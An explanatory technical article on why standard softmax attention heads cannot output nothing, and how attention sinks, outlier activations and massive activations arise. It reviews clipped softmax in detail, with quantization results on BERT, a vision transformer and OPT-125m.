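# Clipped softmax, off-by-one softmax and learned sink logits: letting an attention head output nothing

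## Why a standard attention head cannot output nothing

The transformer is the neural network design behind nearly all current language models. It splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector of numbers for each one, called the residual stream. Each layer adds to these vectors through a feed-forward network, which works on each token separately, and a set of attention heads, which carry information between tokens. Heads tend to specialise. For example, one head in BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, connects direct objects to their verbs.

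For most tokens in a sentence, including adverbs and commas, such a head has nothing useful to add. Adding nothing, or almost nothing, to the residual stream for a given token is called abstention, or a "no-op" in many papers. The standard attention formula rules this out because it uses a function called softmax, which forces the head's weights to sum to one. Wang (2026), in *Abstention and Noise Filtering*, counts abstention as one of two basic operations that softmax attention lacks. Three small changes to the softmax make abstention possible: clipped softmax, which researchers at Qualcomm proposed in 2023; off-by-one softmax, from a post by Evan Miller the same year; and the learned sink logit that OpenAI built into its gpt-oss models in 2025.

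### From logits to the residual stream

For every token $i$, a head multiplies the token's residual-stream vector by three learned matrices and gets three shorter vectors: a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value vector $v_i$. Queries and keys determine where the head reads, and value vectors are what it reads. The attention logit of token $j$ for token $i$ is a raw matching score, the dot product of query and key, scaled by the length $d$ of those vectors:

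$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}$$

The softmax turns the logits into weights, and the head returns the weighted average of the value vectors:

$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(s_{ij})}{\sum_k \exp(s_{ik})}, \qquad y_i = \sum_j a_{ij}\, v_j$$

One more learned matrix brings $y_i$ back to the width of the residual stream, and the model adds the result to token $i$'s vector.

Take a token that can attend to three tokens, with logits 2, 1 and 0. The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1.00, their sum is 11.11, and the weights come out at 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Now suppose that none of the three is relevant, and that all the logits are lower by ten: −8, −9 and −10. The exponentials shrink to about 0.00034, 0.00012 and 0.00005. Their sum shrinks by the same factor, so the weights are again 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Adding any constant $c$ to every logit multiplies the numerator and the denominator by $e^c$,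 which cancels:

$$\frac{e^{s_{ij}+c}}{\sum_k e^{s_{ik}+c}} = \frac{e^c\, e^{s_{ij}}}{e^c \sum_k e^{s_{ik}}} = a_{ij}$$

Softmax is shift-invariant, meaning that only the differences between logits matter, so no logit is low enough on its own to mean "irrelevant". If a head attends over three tokens that all match the query poorly and have equal logits, each token gets a third of the weight, the same as if all three matched well and had equal logits.

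A standard head can output zero, but only if the weighted value vectors cancel exactly. Suppose the three value vectors are single numbers, 4, −2 and 1. The weights above give an output of 2.26, and other weights could give anything between −2 and 4. Putting one third of the weight on the first token and two thirds on the second would give zero, for example, but the head would need a different cancellation for every text. Real value vectors have dozens of dimensions, and the same weights would have to produce zero in every one.

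### How trained heads imitate abstention

An easier way for the head to output almost nothing is to put nearly all its weight on one token whose value vector is close to zero. In the example, changing the first token's value from 4 to 0.01 and setting the logits to 6, 0 and 0 gives weights of 0.995, 0.0025 and 0.0025, and an output of about 0.007. The first token is then an attention sink, meaning a token that receives much attention although its content is irrelevant.

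Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) described the pattern before it had a name, in *What Does BERT Look At?*. When they ran BERT on 1,000 Wikipedia passages, more than half of all attention in layers 6 to 10 went to the separator, a token that BERT's input format places after each segment of text. An even spread would have given the two separators in a passage about 1/64 between them. Clark and colleagues speculated that attending to the separator is a no-op, used when a head's function does not apply, and their checks support this rather well. If the separator instead gathered a summary of its segment for other heads to read, its own attention should range widely over the segment, but more than 90% of it went to the separators themselves. The direct-object head attended to the separator mostly from words that were not nouns, where its function did not apply. From layer 5 on, the gradients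 also indicated that shifting attention to or from the separator would barely change BERT's predictions.

In *Quantizable Transformers*, Bondarenko, Nagel and Blankevoort (2023) examined the size of the value vectors in BERT. They found heads that placed almost all their attention weight on separators, full stops and commas, where the value vectors were small, so the product of weight and value was close to zero. In a vision transformer, heads did the same with uninformative background patches.

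The name "attention sink" came from work on models that generate text. Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, wanted such models to run on endless input by dropping old tokens from memory. When they kept only the latest 1,024 tokens of a long book, Llama-2-13B's perplexity (a measure of prediction error; lower is better) was 5,158. Keeping the first four tokens and the latest 1,020 reduced it to 5.40. Replacing those four tokens with line breaks still gave 5.60. So the model needed some tokens at the start of the text to take up the attention, but their content hardly mattered.

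Sinks are nearly universal in models of this type. Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, counted a head as having a sink if it gave the first token an average weight above 0.3. By that measure, 99% of the heads in LLaMA3-8B had one, and sinks appeared even in a model of 14 million parameters. In their own training runs, sinks formed between steps 1,000 and 2,000 of 20,000. In LLaMA3-8B, the first token's value vectors were far smaller than those of other tokens, as the no-op reading predicts. Its keys were also small, but they produced high logits because they pointed in nearly the same direction as the queries.

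In *Attention Sink in Transformers*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026) survey more than 200 studies and trace sinks to the sum-to-one constraint. They list the no-op account beside several others and note that how training shrinks the value vectors is still unclear. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) offer a rival account in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, arguing that sinks are useful because they keep the vectors of different tokens from blending into one another. The two accounts overlap, since a head that abstains also blends nothing, but their proponents could still disagree about whether a model needs the sink itself or only the abstention. Gu and colleagues provide evidence on this question. When they replaced softmax with a sigmoid that scores each token independently, without requiring the weights to sum to one, models of up to a billion parameters trained without forming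 sinks.

### Why the first token

In BERT, every token can attend to every other token. Models that generate text apply a causal mask, which sets the logits of all later tokens to minus infinity, so a token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. The first token is then the only one visible from every position. Xiao and colleagues reasoned that this makes it the easiest token to train as a sink.

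In *From Attention to Activation*, Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024) tested the idea by training a GPT-2 model without the mask among its first ten tokens. A sink still formed, but on the fifth token. They also trained a model without positional encoding, which gives a transformer each token's position. Attention to the first token fell from 17% of the total to 10%.

Visibility may not be the only reason the first token becomes a sink. The mask also leaves that token nothing else to attend to, so it gives itself a weight of exactly one in every head, and its attention output is its own value vector, unmixed with any other. Kiya, Ohashi and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks*, imposed this condition on the sixteenth token of ordinary text in five trained models. The share of heads with a sink at that position rose from 0.1% to 74% in Llama-3.2-3B and from zero to 51% in Qwen2-7B,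 but only from 4% to 15% in Mistral-7B. Changing the positional code on the first token's keys made little difference in most of the models. An unmixed output can therefore turn a token into a sink, but it cannot be a requirement, because the fifth token in the experiment by Kaul and colleagues was free to attend to nine others. The token's identity also matters. When Kiya and colleagues moved the special token that normally opens a text to position 16, Llama-2-7B had sinks both there and at the first position.

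### Outlier activations, outlier dimensions and massive activations

Attention sinks occur alongside a scattering of extremely large values inside the model. Whether a head's need to output nothing causes them depends on which values one means.

An activation is a single number in a layer's output, one coordinate for one token. An *outlier activation* is many times larger than the others in the same layer. The threshold varies by paper. Bondarenko and colleagues use six standard deviations from the mean, while *Systematic Outliers in Large Language Models* (2025) uses a chosen multiple of the average magnitude.

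An *outlier dimension* is a coordinate of the residual stream that holds outlier activations across many tokens. Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues (2021) showed in *BERT Busters* that disabling a few of them, less than 0.0001% of the model's parameters, badly disrupts BERT. The usual criterion, from Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues (2022) in *LLM.int8()*, is a magnitude of at least 6 in at least 25% of the layers and for at least 6% of the tokens. At 6.7 billion parameters, they counted about 150,000 outliers per sequence, all in six dimensions.

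A *massive activation* is an extreme value found at only a few tokens, usually the first. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) requires a magnitude above 100 and at least roughly 1,000 times the median. For a short sentence, LLaMA2-7B has at most four of them among some 40,000 numbers. They sit in coordinates 1415 and 2533, on the first token and on the first full stop or line break. The largest is about 2,600, against a median of 0.2. They appear abruptly in layer 2 and stay almost constant until layer 30. Setting them to zero wrecked the model, but replacing them with their average over other texts left perplexity unchanged at 5.47, so they behave like built-in constants. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) traces their appearance to a single coordinate at the input of one feed-forward network,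 which produces massive activations when that coordinate's value goes far enough in one direction.

In a table of activations with a row for each token and a column for each coordinate, an outlier dimension is a column with large numbers in many rows, and a massive activation is a single cell. Sun and colleagues found that none of the outlier dimensions in two LLaMA2 models, which had 10 and 25 of them, contained a massive activation. The distinction is less clear in GPT-2 Medium, where Kaul and colleagues found that some columns had outliers at every token, with the most extreme values at the first.

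Sinks also need to be measured separately from massive activations, although the two usually fall on the same token. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) reports that a gated form of attention halved the largest values in the model, while attention to the first token changed by no more than it varies between training runs. A method said to eliminate "outliers" may therefore remove only one of these effects.

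### What outliers spoil, and how researchers measure them

These large values make low-bit storage less accurate. Engineers save memory and time by storing a model's numbers as 8-bit integers. The simplest scheme, which Dettmers and colleagues describe, multiplies a whole block of numbers by 127 divided by its largest magnitude, then rounds to the nearest integer. In the LLaMA2-7B example, the largest value is 2,622, so one integer step covers 20.6 and every number with a magnitude below 10.3 rounds to zero. About a hundred numbers out of tens of thousands would remain nonzero. Finer schemes use a separate scale for each row or keep the outlier dimensions in 16 bits, but they are more complex.

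Large coordinates create a different problem for researchers who study the residual stream, by dominating the lengths of vectors and the similarities between them. *All Bark and No Bite* (Timkey and van Schijndel, 2021) splits cosine similarity, the standard measure of how alike two vectors are, into the contributions of single coordinates. In two layers of the model XLNet, one coordinate out of 768 supplied more than 99% of the average similarity between random tokens, so that coordinate alone made unrelated words look almost identical. The coordinates that dominated the similarity measure were not the ones that most affected the model's predictions.

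Two measures of outliers recur in the experiments. *Kurtosis* describes how heavy the tails of a set of values are. It is the average fourth power of the deviations from the mean, divided by the square of the variance, and is about 3 for a normal distribution. Kurtosis doesn't depend on the overall scale of the values. If 767 of 768 numbers are zero, it is 766 whether the last number is 50 or 5,000. The *maximum infinity norm* does depend on scale. It is the largest absolute activation in a tensor (a block of numbers, such as one layer's output), averaged over the evaluation data, so three batches with maxima of 700, 750 and 755 give 735. Either measure can therefore change while the other stays the same. Figures from different papers are also hard to compare, because Bondarenko and colleagues compute both measures on the outputs of attention layers, whereas Kaul and colleagues compute kurtosis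 on the residual stream, one token position at a time.

The reduction in quality appears as higher *perplexity*, the exponential of the average prediction loss per token. A model that always gives the correct token a probability of one tenth has a perplexity of 10. Lowering the loss by 0.01 lowers perplexity by about 1%.

*W8A8* means that weights and activations are both stored as 8-bit integers. The standard BERT that Bondarenko and colleagues trained had a perplexity of 4.49 before this conversion and a W8A8 perplexity of 1,294 after it, with a standard deviation of 1,046 between repetitions. Because the spread is so wide, the second figure is best taken as a sign that the converted model no longer works, not as a reliable measure of its perplexity.

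## How the need to abstain may produce outlier activations

In June 2023 Bondarenko and colleagues proposed that attention sinks and outlier activations occur together because heads that learn to abstain with a standard softmax drive up values elsewhere in the network. Su and colleagues note that the sum-to-one constraint alone does not identify which values inside the model sustain the sinks. Bondarenko's hypothesis addresses this in four steps, working back from a head's attention weights to the feed-forward layer before it.

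### The four steps

The process starts when a head abstains in the usual way, by putting nearly all its attention weight on a few low-content tokens with small value vectors.

Concentrating the weight like this takes a large gap between logits. Suppose that a head can attend to $n$ tokens, and that one of them has a logit higher by $M$ than all the others, which are equal. *Systematic Outliers in Large Language Models* gives the weight on that token as

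$$a = \frac{e^{M}}{e^{M} + n - 1}$$

If the other tokens together are to keep only a share $\varepsilon$ of the weight, the gap has to be

$$M = \ln(n-1) + \ln\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}$$

With 128 tokens, leaving only 1% of the attention weight for the other 127 requires a logit gap of ln 127 + ln 99, or about 9.4. Leaving 0.1% requires about 11.8. Each further tenfold cut adds about 2.3, and a weight of exactly zero would require an infinite gap. The gap also grows with the length of the text. With 2,048 tokens, leaving 1% requires a gap of about 12.2.

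The third step involves layer normalization, which rescales each token's vector before the next head reads it. It subtracts the mean of the coordinates, divides by their standard deviation and multiplies each coordinate by a learned factor. A large coordinate raises the standard deviation, which reduces its own normalized value. Suppose a vector has 768 coordinates, as in BERT, and all but one have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Before the learned factor, normalization turns a value of 10 in the remaining coordinate into 9.4, 30 into 20.3 and 100 into 26.7. To deliver a large value after normalization, the previous feed-forward layer therefore has to output a much larger one.

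By the same arithmetic, no normalized coordinate can exceed $\sqrt{767}$, or about 27.7, a limit missing from the hypothesis. Increasing a coordinate from 100 to 700 before normalization therefore raises its normalized value by only about 1. The increase mainly shrinks the token's other normalized coordinates, almost sevenfold, which makes the normalized vector nearly the same in every text. That may be useful for a sink, but it is a different mechanism from widening the gap by making one coordinate ever larger.

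Softmax never outputs an exact zero, so the gradient, which determines how training changes each parameter, never vanishes and keeps pushing the gap wider. Bondarenko and colleagues therefore expect outliers to grow stronger the longer training lasts. Their clipped softmax, designed with this in mind, gives no gradient where it cuts a weight to zero. With ordinary softmax, the push does weaken quickly. As the gap widens, the leftover share $\varepsilon$ falls at a rate of $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)$, which is about 0.01 when 1% is left and 0.001 when 0.1% is left.

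### Outliers in BERT and in a vision transformer

For their main evidence, Bondarenko and colleagues fine-tuned BERT-base on MNLI, a set of sentence pairs for judging whether one sentence follows from the other. They ran the validation pairs through the model and recorded outliers in the feed-forward outputs of layers 10 and 11 (of 12), using their threshold of six standard deviations. All the outliers were in seven of the 768 coordinates, mostly 180 and 720. More than 97% were at separators, full stops and commas, the tokens on which abstaining heads place their weight.

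The researchers matched the outlier coordinates to attention heads by position. BERT-base has 12 heads, each working with 64 numbers, so they assigned coordinate 180, which falls in the third block of 64, to head 3. That head showed the usual abstaining pattern, but for some tokens it moved part of the attention weight to other words and so made a partial update.

The numerical match between coordinate 180 and head 3 is weak evidence. The blocks of 64 divide the heads' queries, keys and values, not the residual stream. Each head uses learned matrices to compute these from all 768 coordinates, and another matrix mixes the heads' outputs before they return to the stream, so coordinate 180 has no special connection to head 3. The finding that outliers and attention fall on the same tokens doesn't depend on this match.

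The study's vision transformer had 22 million parameters and classified ImageNet photographs, cutting each one into patches that it treated as tokens. More than 99% of its outliers were in ten coordinates, and they clustered near the edges of the images, where background is more common than the object. A head in the next layer gave most of its attention to the patches with outliers. The value vectors of these patches were not as close to zero as in BERT, and Bondarenko and colleagues tentatively attributed this to the model's small size or shorter training.

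In the vision transformer, distinct outliers were already present right after the step that turns patches into vectors, before any attention layer, which fits the hypothesis less well. Adding a layer normalization at that point, while keeping the standard softmax, reduced the maximum infinity norm from 359 to 81 and kurtosis from 1,018 to 25. Later attention layers could still have shaped those early values through the gradient, but the added normalization removed most of the excess without giving heads a new way to abstain.

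### Correlation and causation

The evidence for the chain so far is correlational. Large activations, high attention and small value vectors would also coincide if the outliers arose for some other reason and heads then used the tokens containing them as sinks. Removing the outliers from a trained model can test whether they keep attention on those tokens. Testing whether the need to abstain creates the outliers is harder, because it requires training new models whose heads can abstain in another way.

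*Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning* (2026) reports a test of the first kind. Between all layers, the test set the three coordinates with the largest massive activations to zero or to their median. In Llama-3-8B, average attention to the first token fell from 0.675 to 0.049 and spread over the rest of the text, while attention to the current and previous tokens hardly changed. In GPT-2, however, attention to the first token stayed at 0.55, and in Pythia-410m it rose from 0.64 to 0.71. Predictions became far worse in all three models, even though the sinks in GPT-2 and Pythia-410m remained. The test used only eight texts, and other coordinates may support the sinks in those two models. Still, the third step seems to describe Llama-3-8B better than it describes the other two.

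The order in which activations and first-token attention jump across layers is compatible with the hypothesis. Activations jumped two layers before first-token attention in GPT-2, one layer before it in Pythia, and in the same layer in Llama-3-8B.

Bondarenko and colleagues also do not explain why the third step requires a larger feed-forward output. Query and key matrices act after normalization, so a model could widen the gap by enlarging those matrices instead. One possible reason is that a single large value in the residual stream can serve heads in many later layers. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) describes this pattern in Llama and Qwen models. One or two early blocks write the massive activations, which last until a few late blocks cancel them by adding values of the opposite sign. In between, normalization turns the affected tokens into nearly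 constant vectors, which later heads can use to form sinks. A different arrangement of the normalization suppressed the massive activations while the sinks remained, so a head can keep its sink without a massive activation, even if the usual design makes the two appear together.

### Which changes to attention prevent outliers

*Systematic Outliers* (2025) reports that in LLaMA2-7B, on 100 texts of 2,048 tokens each, about 95% of the positions with activation outliers also received unusually large amounts of attention. In the third layer, the queries and keys of these tokens lined up in the same two coordinates, which raised their dot products.

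The researchers trained GPT-2 models of about 124 million parameters on roughly 2 billion tokens each, changing only the attention formula. The variants separate two things a sink might provide: a constant that the head adds to its output, and a way to scale down what it reads from the text.

| Attention formula | Can the head scale down what it reads? | Outliers |
|---|---|---|
| Standard softmax | Only through a sink | Yes |
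| Standard softmax plus a fixed learned vector | Only through a sink | Yes |
| Standard softmax plus a learned vector whose strength depends on the input | Only through a sink | Yes |
| One extra learned key and value inside the softmax | Yes | No |
| Standard softmax output times a factor that depends on the input | Yes | No |
| Sigmoid in place of softmax | Yes | No |

The most informative comparison is between the third and fourth rows. Both variants add a learned vector in an amount that depends on the input, but only in the fourth can this vector take attention weight from the text, so that the weights on real tokens sum to less than one. Outliers disappeared only in the fourth. This is much better evidence for the hypothesis than the overlap, because it comes from testing the effect of changing the supposed cause. However, the models were small, and each variant apparently had one training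 run. A Llama-style model of 120 million parameters with the input-dependent factor also had no outliers.

The paper's theoretical argument is less convincing. It attributes outliers to steep gradients that arise when one token dominates the softmax. But the derivative of a weight $a$ with respect to its own logit is $a(1-a)$, which never exceeds 0.25 and drops to about 0.01 when $a$ reaches 99%. A weak gradient that never reaches zero, as in the fourth step of Bondarenko and colleagues' argument, fits the formula better.

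### Concentration without a need to abstain

Varre, Rofin and Flammarion (2026), in *Gradient Flow Polarizes Softmax Outputs towards Low-Entropy Solutions*, proved that such a push exists in a simplified head. The head returns a weighted average of several vectors, and training adjusts both the vectors and the logits $s_j$ behind the weights $a_j$. The aim is an output that points in a fixed target direction. Let $u_j$ measure how far vector $j$ points that way, and let $\bar u$ be the weighted average of these numbers. Under logistic loss, the usual loss for choosing between two classes, they change at the rates

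$$\dot s_j \propto a_j\,(u_j - \bar u), \qquad \dot u_j \propto a_j$$

A vector that is slightly ahead of the average gains weight. With more weight it learns faster, which puts it further ahead. In the limit one vector has all the weight, although an even mixture would have solved the task just as well. This happens very slowly. The bound on the other vectors' weights falls as $1/\log^2 t$, where $t$ is training time, so going from a thousand units of time to a million only divides it by four. With squared loss, the total push toward concentration is finite, and the weight only partly concentrates on one vector.

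This supports the fourth step but makes the first less necessary, because the simplified head doesn't need to abstain. In the theorem, the winning vector grows without limit along the target direction, whereas the value vectors of real sinks are unusually small. The theorem may therefore explain why attention collapses onto one token, but it doesn't explain why that token contributes so little.

Varre and colleagues also compared two 7-billion-parameter language models, one with softmax and one with sigmoid attention, matched in settings and computing power. The softmax heads gave a clearly larger share of their weight to a single token. They studied massive activations only in a toy model, in which the same vectors determine both the logits and the output, and some of these vectors diverged from the rest. Their proof assumes infinitely small training steps and no adaptive step sizes. It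 therefore cannot confirm or rule out a rival explanation, that outliers come from Adam, the standard optimizer, which adapts the step size for each parameter.

### Logits and outliers during training

If the hypothesis is right, logits should spread apart as a model learns. Dong, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Outlier Dynamics in LLM NVFP4 Pretraining*, tracked logits while training models in NVFP4, NVIDIA's 4-bit number format. In the softmax model, a version of Qwen3, the largest logit rose from 4 to 10, the kurtosis of the logits increased, and the attention weights became more concentrated. If a token attends to 4,096 tokens, the length of the training texts, and all logits but the largest are zero, the token with the largest logit receives 1.3% of the weight when that logit is 4 and 84% when it is 10.

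Early in training, large activations appeared in changing coordinates. Later they settled in a few fixed ones, but the largest magnitudes levelled off or declined instead of growing along with the logits. This counts against the prediction that outliers keep growing with longer training, at least over the length of these runs. Dong and colleagues describe their conclusions about the sources of outliers as largely based on correlations.

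Researchers have also found sources of outlier activations outside the softmax. Many current models use a feed-forward layer called SwiGLU, which multiplies two projections of the same input. During training the two projection matrices became more alike, so the product came closer to squaring its input and amplified large values. Another source was in a model with gated linear attention, which has no softmax. Its gates control how much past information the model keeps, and they approach complete forgetting only when their inputs are extremely negative. Those inputs ranged from about −120 to 80.

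## Clipped softmax

The last step in Bondarenko and colleagues' hypothesis is that outliers keep growing because softmax weights never reach exactly zero. They designed clipped softmax to stop this growth by letting weights reach zero. It stretches the softmax output slightly beyond the range from 0 to 1, then sets values below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1. It does not change the queries, keys or value vectors.

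### The formula and its cut-off

In full, the function is

$$\mathrm{clip}\big((\zeta-\gamma)\cdot\mathrm{softmax}(x)+\gamma,\ 0,\ 1\big)$$

where $x$ stands for one token's attention logits, and the clip turns negative numbers into 0 and numbers above 1 into 1. The constants ζ (at least 1) and γ (at most 0) stay fixed during training. The stretch moves a softmax weight of 0 to γ and a weight of 1 to ζ, so ζ = 1 and γ = 0 give back the ordinary softmax.

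A softmax weight $a$ becomes exactly zero when its stretched value is zero or less:

$$(\zeta-\gamma)\,a+\gamma \le 0 \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad a \le \frac{-\gamma}{\zeta-\gamma}$$

The 2023 paper omits the minus sign from this cut-off, evidently by mistake, since the cut-off would then be negative and no weight could fall below it. Weights of at least $(1-\gamma)/(\zeta-\gamma)$ become exactly one.

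With ζ = 1 and γ = −0.03, clipped softmax sets any attention weight below 0.03/1.03, or about 0.029, to zero. A head that spreads its attention evenly over 128 tokens gives each a weight of 0.0078. Stretching changes each weight to −0.022 and clipping raises it to 0, so the head outputs exactly zero without needing a sink or small value vectors. The weights don't have to be even. If one token's logit is higher than the other 127, which are equal, the output stays at zero until the gap reaches about 1.34. Abstaining through a sink took a gap of about 9.4 for the same number of tokens.

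A head can still attend to a single token. If that token has a softmax weight of 0.5 and the other 127 share the rest, the clipped weights are 0.485 for that token and zero for the others.

Clipped softmax is shift-invariant, like ordinary softmax, because it depends on the logits only through the softmax. Lowering all the logits by the same amount therefore has no effect, and a head abstains by making them nearly equal instead. But equal logits can also mean that all the tokens matter equally, and the weights are zero in that case too. At this setting at most 34 tokens can keep a weight above zero, so a head cannot, for example, average over 50 relevant tokens.

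### What happens to the gradient

The clip is flat outside the range from 0 to 1. A small change in a weight well below the cut-off leaves the output at zero, so no gradient passes back through that weight. Bondarenko and colleagues rely on this to stop outliers from growing.

The logit of a clipped token can still move, however. Every softmax weight depends on all the logits, so a weight that survives the clip sends some gradient to the logits of the tokens that did not. Let $g_j$ be the gradient that reaches the softmax weight $a_j$, which is zero for clipped tokens. The gradient for the logit $s_k$ is then

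$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial s_k} = a_k\Big(g_k - \sum_j a_j g_j\Big)$$

For a clipped token, $g_k$ is zero, but the sum can still be nonzero. The gradient vanishes for all of a row's logits only when the clip removes every weight in that row.

In principle, a strongly negative γ could switch most heads off before they had learned anything, because new models start with small logits and nearly even weights. To start learning, those heads would then depend on the few weights above the cut-off and on changes elsewhere in the network. Clipping did no visible harm in BERT, where the clipped model ended with a slightly better perplexity than the standard one.

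### Choosing γ

The average softmax weight over $T$ tokens is $1/T$, so a fixed γ clips more aggressively in long texts than in short ones. Bondarenko and colleagues therefore set

$$\gamma = -\frac{\alpha}{T}$$

where $T$ is the maximum sequence length in training. With ζ = 1 the cut-off becomes $\alpha/(T+\alpha)$, which is close to α times the even share. An α of 3, for example, means that a token must receive about three times its even share to count at all.

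"Quantizable Transformers" tested six values of α from 1/4 to 8 by training a six-layer BERT on Wikipedia text with five maximum lengths from 32 to 256 tokens. Values of α between 2 and 4 greatly reduced the outliers at every length and kept perplexity good.

They had also tested, in the full BERT-base with 109 million parameters and a length of 128, whether clipping at zero or clipping at one does the work:

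| γ | ζ | Perplexity | Maximum infinity norm | Kurtosis | W8A8 perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 (standard softmax) | 4.49 | 735 | 3,076 | 1,294 |
| 0 | 1.003 | 4.48 | 715 | 2,159 | 451 |
| 0 | 1.03 | 4.49 | 741 | 1,707 | 1,469 |
| −0.003 | 1 | 4.46 | 688 | 2,149 | 636 |
| −0.03 | 1 | 4.41 | 20 | 80 | 4.55 |
| −0.003 | 1.003 | 4.47 | 683 | 2,494 | 268 |
| −0.03 | 1.03 | 4.43 | 22 | 73 | 4.56 |

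Only clipping at zero improves results. Raising ζ above 1 does not help, with or without a negative γ, so the researchers kept ζ at 1 in later experiments.

They take the table as support for their hypothesis that heads need exact zeros. The row with γ = −0.003 complicates this, because heads can already produce exact zeros at that setting. If a head gives one token a logit 5.3 above the other 127, the weights of those 127 all fall below the cut-off, and the pressure to widen the gap should then largely stop. Yet the maximum norm hardly changed. A head at this setting still cannot output nothing without a sink, since equal weights would add up to 0.62 after clipping. Equal weights are clipped to zero only when γ is below about −0.008.

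A finer series of runs fits this reading fairly well. As γ went from −0.005 to −0.01 to −0.015, the maximum norm fell from 407 to 198 to 39, and W8A8 perplexity fell from 75 to 7.1 to 4.54. So the freedom to abstain without a sink, more than exact zeros themselves, may have removed the outliers in BERT.

The rule of 2 to 4 for α holds for the small BERT it came from, but fits the vision transformer less well. With 196 patches per image, uniform attention gives each patch a weight of about 0.005. In shortened training runs, γ = −0.003 already lowered the maximum norm from 426 to 99, although uniform weights would survive that cut-off. A γ of −0.03, or an α of about 6, reduced accuracy from 78.8% to 70.3%.

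### Results on BERT and the vision transformer

The best BERT setting was γ = −0.025, or α = 3.2. Perplexity improved from 4.49 to 4.39, the maximum norm fell from 735 to 21.5, and kurtosis fell from 3,076 to 80. After conversion to 8-bit integers, the clipped model had a perplexity of 4.52, compared with 1,294 for the standard model. Each figure is an average over two training runs, with three repetitions of the conversion. Clipping increased training time by less than 1%, from 92.8 to 93.6 hours on one type of NVIDIA processor.

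The figure of 1,294 exaggerates the benefit of clipping, because it also reflects the crude way Bondarenko and colleagues converted the weights, using the full range from the smallest to the largest. When they stored the weights in 6 bits and kept activations at 8, standard BERT had a perplexity of 598 with that method, but only 6.49 with a range that minimised the squared rounding error. The clipped model had perplexities of 4.64 and 4.56 respectively. Clipping still gives lower perplexity with the better conversion, by a smaller but still large margin. With 6 bits for both weights and activations, perplexity was 42.8 for standard BERT and 6.64 for the clipped model.

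The vision transformer showed similar improvements, but its clipped model also had an additional layer normalization after the patch embedding. ImageNet accuracy rose from 80.75% to 80.89% before 8-bit conversion and from 69.24% to 79.77% after it. The maximum norm fell from 359 to 73.7 and kurtosis from 1,018 to 22.9. The additional layer normalization alone, with standard softmax, gave 80.98% accuracy before conversion and 79.62% after it. The clipping was also extremely weak, because a γ of −0.0001 removes only weights below a fiftieth of the even share.

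The fairer test leaves out the additional normalization in both models. In that test, clipping with γ = −0.003 raised 8-bit accuracy from 69.24% to 78.71% and cut the maximum norm to 69, but it lowered accuracy before conversion from 80.75% to 80.24%. Clipping therefore works on this model, although a single layer normalization works slightly better.

### The failure on OPT-125m

OPT, a family of text-generating models from Meta, uses a causal mask, unlike BERT and the vision transformer. Bondarenko and colleagues trained the 125-million-parameter version for 125,000 steps on the same books and Wikipedia text as BERT, using sequences of 512 tokens.

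Clipping failed on this model. Perplexity rose from 15.84 to 16.29, and W8A8 perplexity rose from 21.18 to 37.20. The maximum norm fell from 340 to 63.2, but kurtosis rose from 1,778 to 19,728. The researchers had no explanation and left it for future work. Gated attention, the other method in their paper, worked on the same model.

The paper's appendix shows that this comparison, too, mixes two changes. The clipped model used γ = −12/512 and also weight decay on the scaling factors of its layer normalizations, which pulls those factors toward zero during training. The standard model with a perplexity of 15.84 had no such decay. With the same decay in both, the results are:

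| Softmax | Perplexity | Maximum infinity norm | Kurtosis | W8A8 perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 15.96 | 87.7 | 2,080 | 39.5 ± 16.6 |
| Clipped, α = 1 | 15.99 | 106.4 | 5,764 | 185 ± 220 |
| Clipped, α = 2 | 15.90 | 102.0 | 11,290 | 60.9 ± 52.7 |
| Clipped, α = 4 | 15.86 | 83.1 | 17,174 | 84.6 ± 10.6 |
| Clipped, α = 8 | 16.13 | 61.5 | 19,204 | 42.6 ± 3.6 |
| Clipped, α = 12 | 16.29 | 63.2 | 19,727 | 37.2 ± 2.4 |

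Weight decay, not clipping, caused most of the fall in the maximum norm. At α = 12, clipping neither improved nor worsened the 8-bit result relative to the matching standard model, but it raised perplexity by about 2%. At α = 4 there was no such increase, but the 8-bit result was poor.

The rise in kurtosis is compatible with the fall in the maximum. If the extremes stay where they are and the variance of the whole set drops to a third, kurtosis grows ninefold, which is about the size of the rise from 2,080 to 19,727. Clipping could have this effect by setting many attention outputs to zero, since the paper measures kurtosis on those outputs. The high kurtosis would then be partly a sign that heads do output nothing. This would not explain why BERT's kurtosis fell with clipping.

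### Fine-tuning and shorter inputs

The results so far all come from models tested on the same kind and length of text they were trained on. In *Is It a Free Lunch for Removing Outliers during Pretraining?*, Liao and Monz (2024) studied what happens after that training. They trained BERT models from scratch with ordinary and clipped softmax, using a larger batch size and a higher learning rate than the original study.

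The 2023 result held in their BERT-base before any fine-tuning. Clipping with α = 3.2 improved perplexity from 4.71 to 4.51, lowered the maximum norm from 3,857 to 79, and reduced W8A8 perplexity from 4,613 to 4.93. Clipping improved W8A8 perplexity less in BERT-large, from 5.54 to 4.78, because the standard model already quantized well. This difference may not be due to size, since BERT-large was trained with a seventh of the learning rate used for the smaller models.

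They then fine-tuned BERT-base, in full precision, on GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks. The standard model averaged 81.7 and the clipped one 68.2. The clipped model scored lower on every task, but the gap varied widely. On MNLI the score fell from 83.1 to 81.0. On CoLA, which asks whether a sentence is grammatical, it fell from 61.6 to 37.6, and on STS-B, which asks how similar two sentences are, it fell from 85.3 to 41.8. For anyone planning to fine-tune the model, these lower scores would far outweigh the benefit of 8-bit storage.

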